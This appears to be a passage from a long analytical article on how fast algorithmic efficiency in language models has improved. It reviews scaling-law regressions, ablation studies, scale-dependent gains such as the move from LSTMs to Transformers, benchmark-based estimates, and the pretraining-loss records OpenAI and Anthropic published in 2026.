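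Ho and colleagues had already proposed one. Their exponents are close to those of the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, and far from those of Hoffmann and colleagues. The two laws diverge sharply for very small and very large models but have similar slopes from roughly 10^19 to 10^22 operations. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, so the two laws are hard to tell apart using these data.

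This is a good reply to the ninefold figure, because the estimated rate depends on how much extra data reduces the loss of the models in the sample, and two laws with very different exponents can give nearly the same reduction. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, of which 0.5 comes from having too little data. With an exponent of 0.37 on that part, 1% more data lowers the loss by about 0.0018. An exponent of 0.06 on the whole loss lowers it by nearly the same amount, so leaving out E makes low exponents more likely. Ho and colleagues doubted that this explained their low exponents, since the exponents barely changed when they put E back, but their data don't determine E well enough for that test to settle the question.

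Whitfill's own formula also counts against selection as the full explanation. It multiplies the true exponent by 1 + k to get the estimated one, so a fall from 0.37 to 0.040 requires a k of about −0.89. The two simulated results imply that training sets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year, which makes s about 0.95. An estimated rate of 0.90 would then correspond to a true rate of about −0.75, which would mean that algorithms were rapidly getting worse. If extra data helped as much as an exponent of 0.37 suggests, the growth of training sets alone should have reduced the loss by much more than it fell.

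The ninefold correction is therefore not believable as it stands, but the objection behind it still applies. Even a k of −0.25 would make the true rate about half the published one. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 estimate.

### Comparisons that hold more fixed

Whitfill proposed two remedies. Researchers could randomly assign compute or algorithms in experiments, so that neither depends on the other. They could also look for what economists call an instrument, something that changed how much compute labs used without affecting the quality of their algorithms. Whitfill didn't name one, but a chip shortage that hit some labs harder than others might qualify, unless it also pushed those labs to find more efficient methods.

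*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) later took this approach in part. It measures performance by time horizon instead of loss. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to estimate the benefit of extra compute. The developer trained the models in each family with nearly the same methods, so differences in algorithms cannot explain why the larger ones do better. In the paper's model, the growth of the time horizon equals the benefit of extra compute multiplied by the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency. The estimated benefit can therefore be used to calculate the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

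The study's estimate was about 3.5 times per year, close to the 2.7 from the regression on losses. This makes a ninefold overstatement even less likely. But the evidence comes from only two families, and the benefit of extra compute seemed to level off for the largest models. Ho listed the study in 2026 with an interval of 2 to 40 times per year.

The direct method is also back in use. In a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors try to train a language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The rules also fix the training data and limit the model to about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimated how many operations each record run used. Nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations rather than running them faster.

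The training compute needed has fallen about 30-fold in the seven years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, or 1.6-fold per year, which means it halved every 17 months. Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would add another factor of ten and raise the rate to about 2.2-fold per year. The higher rate is much less certain, because OpenAI never reported how many passes GPT-2 made through its training data, and other researchers' figures range from 12 to 100. The lower rate may be too high for models in general, because contributors compete on one small model and some of their tricks probably do not work on larger ones.

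*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar check based on cost. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and by 2026 nanochat could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That 600-fold fall means the cost halved about every nine months, partly because hardware got cheaper. The post suggests a split into a factor of 6 for hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware, and 8 for better data. Excluding the hardware factor, the halving time is about 13 months. Learning algorithms alone would halve the cost only every three years. The split is a guess, but it shows how much the estimated rate depends on whether better data counts as algorithmic progress.

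### What has happened to the eight-month figure

The estimate of 8.4 months is still in use, but its author now considers it much more uncertain. Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI reports that Whitfill found a programming error in the original analysis, which changed the results only slightly. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval became 1.5 to 64 times per year, or halving times of 20 to 2 months. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues, also published in February 2026, still gives the narrower range of 2 to 6 times per year.

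Ho's own best guess is now higher, at about 10 times per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, it includes techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Ho also considered newer work that uses benchmark scores instead of losses, such as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether an intelligence explosion is plausible. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency progress into a rate of 2.5 times per year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate measures the compute needed to run a model, and the other three concern training. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion is plausible, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of this rate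 differ by a factor of ten.

Even if every lab had equally good methods, the augmented law would still assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some of the most important innovations save a larger proportion in larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how this affects the regression. Suppose a new design is N times as efficient as the old one at the scale of 2018, and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If labs adopt it in 2018 and then only build larger models, the regression will show a further tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025, or about 39% a year, although nobody has improved the algorithm since 2018.

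## Testing AI innovations one at a time

The regressions on past language models cannot identify which methods reduced the compute needed for training. Researchers can investigate this by training models with and without a particular innovation, which can also show whether it saves as much in a large model as in a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues did this for several well-known changes to language models made between 2012 and 2023. At the small scale they tested, the changes together reduced training compute only about eightfold, far less than the 22,000-fold gain the regression implied. They attribute most of the difference to two changes that save proportionally more as compute grows.

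### Gains that vary with compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to match an old method's performance. If the old method needs 6 × 10^18 operations and the new one needs 2 × 10^18, the gain is 3. Earlier work usually gave each innovation a single gain. Gundlach and colleagues instead define the gain as a function f of the old method's compute C, so that the new method matches the old one's performance with compute C/f(C).

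An innovation is scale-invariant if f has the same value at every C. One small experiment is then enough to measure f. If f changes with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, much as merge sort's advantage over insertion sort depends on the length of the list. f is undefined where the old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's performance, because no amount of extra compute would close the gap.

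### Removing one innovation at a time

In an ablation, researchers take a working system, remove one part or replace it with an older version, and measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the smallest GPT-2. After each replacement, they retuned the learning rate, retrained the model, and compared how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every version could reach. It is a poor score, equivalent to choosing the next token from 200 equally likely ones.

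| Part of the model or its training | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which transforms signals inside a layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding, which marks the order of tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Place where the model rescales its signals | After attention | Before attention | 1.87 |
| Rescaling method | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
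| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05 |
| Optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an innovation generally reported larger gains from it than later papers that used it for comparison. A total based on inventors' own figures would therefore probably be too high.

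Next, they reverted the activation function, positional encoding, normalization and schedule together to make a "Retro" Transformer like the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured factor was 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. Here the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so the second shortfall is almost entirely the first one counted again.

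Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

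### Adding innovations to an older model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added innovations to a plain version of GPT-2. They trained models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the plain model took to reach its final loss by the number the altered model took to reach the same loss.

| Innovation | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
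|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positional encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Here the gains roughly multiply. Multiplying the first three gives 3.65 for the small model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80. This fits the car analogy, because a new part in an old system need not cause the extra damage that an old part does in a new system. But FlashAttention performs the same calculation with less data movement, so it saves time rather than operations, and the test in effect combined only two innovations.

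Sanderson and colleagues call the first three innovations compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale. They call the last two compute-dependent, because they hurt the small model and were roughly neutral in the larger one. The results support this division only loosely, since the combined gain from the first three fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size.

The published gains for the last two are also hard to reconcile with the losses in the same table. In the larger model, the loss was 3.535 with multi-query attention and 3.418 with sparse attention, both lower than the plain model's 3.542, so both gains should be at least 1 by the definition used. If the losses are right, sparse attention was harmful in the smaller model and clearly useful in the larger one, which would be better evidence for scale dependence than the published gains are. Even so, results from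 two sizes so close together are weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

### Transformers and LSTMs at different scales

To measure scale dependence directly, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers, Retro Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

to the best loss L at each amount of compute C. The constant 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid on this text. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore removes 19.3% of the avoidable loss in the modern Transformer, 18.5% in the Retro version, and only 14.3% in the LSTM.

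The gain function follows from setting the losses of two designs equal. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer,

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ constant × C^0.28,

where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. At a loss of 5.3 the advantage is 7.9-fold, and at a second, lower loss it is 29-fold. With this exponent, the LSTM needs roughly a hundred times more compute to get from the first loss to the second. The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents, so the four innovations that separate them seem to be close to scale-invariant.

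The earlier evidence on exponents that Gundlach and colleagues review is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but a 2022 study of translation found little difference between Transformers and hybrids with LSTM parts.

### Balancing model size and data

The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the data should grow faster. Their fitted law makes the model about 2.8 times larger and the dataset 3.5 times larger. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it.

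Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change rather than measuring it in experiments. They assumed Hoffmann's law was correct, put Kaplan's choices of model size and data into it, and calculated how much less compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives almost no reduction in compute at 10^19 operations, a 1.2-fold reduction at 10^20, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7-fold at 10^23.

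This may be why the mistake lasted two years. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the correction mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) concludes more generally from his work with Sanderson that laboratories with a lot of compute can find valuable methods that look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments approach the scale of the largest models. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which may be enough to reveal the effect.

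### Reconstructing the 22,000-fold gain

At the scale of the ablations, the known innovations account for far less progress than the regression estimate. Gundlach and colleagues multiply their factor of 7.9 by estimates from other research of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

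They then extend the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

A factor of 352, for example, is 8.5 of the 11.7 total doublings, or 72%. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

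How much each of those two changes contributed is less certain than their combined gain. All the Transformers in the experiments had plenty of data, so the figure for the "Transformer with Kaplan's balance" had to be calculated. A larger correction for the balance would lower the 352 by the same factor and leave the combined gain unchanged.

The total gain, 3,360-fold, is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could account for the difference. A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 works out to 2.1-fold per year. For a developer who stayed at 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware.

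### The rate depends on the reference algorithm

Suppose a laboratory adopts an improved Transformer in 2019 and never changes it, but increases its training compute tenfold every two years. The table shows how much compute two older designs would need to match each new model, with the laboratory's 2019 compute set to 1.

| Year | Compute used | LSTM would need | Gain over LSTM | Plain Transformer would need | Gain over plain Transformer |
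|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 10 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 2023 | 100 | 4,000 | 40 | 200 | 2 |

The laboratory's algorithms improve by 41% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to the plain Transformer. The second figure better describes what its researchers did after 2019. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern in their extrapolated curves, where a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to ordinary Transformers.

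Someone who compares each model with the LSTM could therefore mistake growing compute for a stream of new ideas. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper to calculate that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose historically, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 operations. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

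A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a regression need not have this flaw, because it could in principle show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. In practice, compute is so closely correlated with date that their effects are hard to separate.

### How much rests on the extrapolation

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers scale dependence a plausible explanation for much of the measured progress, but objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" from such small experiments. The slopes could change at larger scales, and small errors in them greatly change the estimated gain. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves anchored to the measured losses at 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. An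 earlier version of the paper put the gain at 6,930, twice the present figure. The result's rough agreement with 22,000 is therefore weak evidence that the list of innovations is nearly complete.

The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate at several sizes, and checked that a two-layer version did worse than the one-layer version they used. But they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers. Better settings for large LSTMs would shrink the gap. Something similar happened with SGD, an optimizer that people long considered much worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

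Other errors probably make the total too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 12,000. A commenter on a post about the paper by MIT FutureTech, where most of its authors work, suggests that the low estimates may come from how the models are compared. Mixture-of-experts models, the commenter says, need more data per active parameter than ordinary ones, so giving both the same amount understates the gain.

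Another commenter, on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists more than a dozen untested techniques from recent Chinese models, including an optimizer called Muon that is said to double efficiency. One of the paper's authors replied that these fall outside its period, which ends in 2023. That is a fair defense of the reconstruction, but its results cannot be assumed to hold for current models. The paper also leaves out training after the initial stage. It cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using about ten times more initial training compute, though these models use more computation per answer.

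### Testing old and new training data

Scale dependence can explain progress only while compute is growing. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely reason.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained new models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations per run. Because loss is not comparable across different training texts, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, the 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain over the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over GPT-2's.

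Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures show more overlap. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, but they measured a joint gain of 1.57 times per year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total, as it did in the ablations.

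The 12-fold gain cannot be added to Gundlach's reconstruction either, because the reconstruction measures loss on a fixed kind of text, where better training data helps less than on benchmarks. The gain may also be smaller in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully selected text because they have little capacity, while large ones can use almost anything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped less as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best. An experiment at 10^19 operations could therefore understate progress in model design and overstate progress in data.

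## Estimating the rate from benchmark scores and recent training losses

Most of the estimates so far measure performance by loss. Many models later go through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards them for completing tasks, and a loss measured before that stage leaves out what it adds. Labs also rarely publish the losses of their best models. Benchmark scores are public and cover the finished model, so several recent estimates use them instead. Their central figures are higher, with the training compute needed for the same performance falling by a factor of 6 to 60 each year, but they also include gains that may not come from better algorithms. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, but not the compute figures needed to calculate a rate.

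### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is usually informative for only a year or two. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%, so it cannot rank the models in either group. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and three colleagues joined many short-lived benchmarks into one long record. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

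score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 5, a model with a capability of 2 scores 50%, one at 1.5 scores 8%, and one at 2.5 scores 92%.

The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model needs a score on every benchmark. If models A and B share an easy benchmark, and B and C share a hard one, the fit can still compare A with C. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

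One number cannot describe a model completely. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than the formula predicts on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The benchmarks also lean toward mathematics and reasoning and cover only a small part of economically useful work.

### From capability to compute

To get a rate of algorithmic progress, the researchers related capability to training compute F:

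C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, since models in a family are trained similarly. Whitfill and colleagues also made their estimate within families. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise through compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about 6-fold per year. By this estimate, better methods and data account for slightly more than half of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year.

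The rate depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k raises the estimate because more of the observed improvement is then attributed to b, and each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their overall range is 1 to 50. Each family has only four models.

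They also estimated k from all models at once. This raised k to 0.22 and lowered the rate to 2.7-fold, but later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this k includes some of the benefit of the better methods. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20-fold. Reasonable treatments of nearly the same data therefore give 2.7, 6 and 20, a wider spread than some of the individual confidence intervals.

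As a check, the researchers compared models directly within narrow bands of capability. In each band, they found the first model and fitted a line through later models that each used less compute than any before. Ten bands gave rates from 2- to 400-fold per year, with a median of 10-fold. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300-fold, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which overlaps most of it, gave 10-fold. The researchers call this method "quite unreliable". Each band has only 6 to 12 models, so one unusual model can determine the slope.

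### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached. Frontier progress is the gain that better methods give at the largest training scale in use. Suppose the best model of 2024 took 100 units of compute to train, and a 2025 model matches it with 5. Catch-up progress is then 20-fold. If a laboratory also trains a model with 2025 methods and all 100 units, and matching that model with 2024 methods would have taken 300 units, frontier progress is 3-fold.

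Catch-up progress can be faster or slower than progress at the frontier. It gains more from carefully selected data and imitation of larger models, which help small models most. Scale-dependent improvements, such as the move from LSTMs to Transformers, speed up frontier progress more. Catch-up progress is also much easier to observe because the older model already exists. Measuring frontier progress would require training a 300-unit model with outdated methods, which nobody does just to make the comparison.

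The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cannot separate the two, because it assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The 6-fold rate comes from tracking the most capable models. When the researchers instead tracked the models with the highest b at each date, which can include small and efficient ones, the rate was 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

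### The 60-fold estimate

The highest of these central figures comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which is explicitly about catch-up. It covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, the author picked out the models that used less compute than any earlier model at or above that level, and fitted a line through them. The slope is the rate of progress for that level.

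The two headline numbers summarize these slopes in different ways. The first is an average of their logarithms, with a subjective weight for each level. It comes to 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, or about 60-fold, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The second is the median slope, 16-fold per year, which gives a halving time of about three months. The two results are far apart because the slopes range from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold per year. The median is the safer summary, since a few extreme slopes can pull up the average even after taking logarithms.

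Some of the measured progress may be an artifact of the method. A model enters a line only if it used less compute than every earlier one, so no line can slope upward. Even random errors in the compute estimates would produce occasional new lows, which would look like progress. Progress will also look faster if the first model at some level was wasteful, because later models will beat it easily. When the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which a critic considered wasteful, the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. This addresses the objection about those two models, but it doesn't correct for models missing from the data. If a company reached some level earlier with less compute and never disclosed how much, the line starts too high and falls too steeply.

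The author also compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models as a sanity check. Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences between laboratories, but it does not show that the gain came from algorithms, because the newer model may have been trained on a larger model's outputs. For a similar reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves the Qwen 2.5 family out of its main estimate.

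After weighing this evidence against earlier work, MIRI's author expected catch-up progress of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. That interval corresponds to halving times between one year and about seven weeks. The data support this range better than the 60-fold figure in the title.

### Whether these gains come from algorithms

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Suppose an old model took 10^24 operations to train, and a new one matches it with 10^23 after learning from a teacher that took 10^25. The catch-up figure is 10-fold, although producing the new model from scratch, including the teacher, took about ten times as much compute as the old one. The saving is real for anyone who already has the teacher, but it depends on someone having trained the teacher first.

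When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* included distilled models, its central estimate fell slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold, so there is no sign that distillation inflated it. But companies often don't disclose distillation, and even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from a larger one. Distillation probably matters more for the 60-fold estimate, which is based on the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute.

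Better training data also raises scores without any change in the algorithm. In the small models that Patel and Han trained, data and model design together brought a gain of only about 1.6-fold per year, well below both 6-fold and 60-fold. The rest could come from later stages of training, from distillation, or from effects that appear only in larger models. Patel and Han add that much research on model design lets developers use more compute, for example by keeping very large training runs stable. A measure of compute saved would not include that contribution.

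Developers may also train on material that resembles the benchmarks. To test for this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares capability estimates from recent benchmarks for which a major laboratory had published its own score with estimates from those for which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published scores. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar gaps, so the difference may be chance. If it were real, it would matter, because at the average k, 0.12 units are worth a doubling of compute. If that advantage built up over one year, it would double the measured rate for that year. If it built up over three years, it would raise the rate by about 27%. The test is also weak, because developers can prepare for a benchmark without publishing a score on it.

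The largest problem is the extra computation that reasoning models use for each answer. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss after initial training but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On the scale that puts GPT-4 at 1.60, the two models are 0.74 units apart. At the average k, a developer would need about 80 times more training compute to gain that much by scaling alone.

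Reinforcement learning is a better method, so its contribution can reasonably count as algorithmic progress. But the measure leaves out the extra computation used by the longer answers. Suppose an old model takes a million units of computation to train and one unit per answer, while a new one takes 100,000 to train and 20 per answer. The new model looks ten times as efficient, but after about 47,000 answers it has used more computation in total than the old one.

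Capability scores do not separate these causes either. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster when, within a few months, models used more compute per answer, developers relied more on reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, but not on the fourth, which is based on a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the speed-up was specific to the kinds of task that developers trained for.

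### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss, the loss after initial training, avoids several of these problems because it does not depend on reinforcement learning or longer answers. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards and acknowledged that publishing it would help competitors.

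OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-3.5 had roughly that loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4 reached about 0.91 (40%), and a model at about 0.76 (47%) began producing major results in mathematics.

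Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10.

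The loss fell unevenly during the slow period. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered it by 0.08, about as much as the fitted line falls in the whole period before the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. The sevenfold ratio therefore compares a rapid fall with a mostly flat period.

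In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not require a sudden burst of discovery. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity it could not use before. If this is right, much of the algorithmic progress happened in 2024 and 2025 but appears in the record as progress in 2026.

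Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives some support to this view. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

### What the losses show without compute figures

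A standard scaling law predicts that if a company kept its methods fixed and increased its compute by the same factor every year, its loss would fall by less each year. A sharp acceleration therefore means that compute grew much faster, methods or data improved much faster, or the measurement was flawed. We cannot tell which of these happened from OpenAI's losses alone. Raschka asked for the same graph with training compute in place of dates.

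The first step would be to convert the fall in loss into an equivalent increase in compute, which requires the scaling law for this text. The table shows how much more compute the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take with unchanged methods, using the law L = E + A/C^α with illustrative values of E and α.

| Unavoidable loss E | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.4 | about 1,060-fold | 33-fold |

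The next step would be to divide out the growth in actual compute. If the right figure were 33-fold, better methods and data would account for all of it if the later model used the same amount of compute as GPT-4, and none of it if the later model used 33 times as much. A loss that falls seven times as fast is therefore not evidence that algorithms improved seven times as fast.

METR could examine Anthropic's progress more closely because the company let a small team see its training compute and internal benchmark results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.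 This is better evidence of faster progress in methods or data than OpenAI's training losses are, though it measures how much faster scores improved rather than how much compute was saved.

Benchmark scores and losses also show improvement at different times. Epoch AI's capability index, a rescaled and updated version of the common scale, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, at the end of OpenAI's long plateau in loss. Neither that index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026 like the one in loss. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that progress in this skill could have raised scores while loss stayed flat. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

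### One company's code as the test text

OpenAI measured all 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. Because this text is private, models are unlikely to have seen it on the public internet. But code is only one kind of text, and a model trained on a larger share of code should predict it better without necessarily improving at anything else. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training mix. Related models might also predict the text better if earlier OpenAI models wrote some of it.

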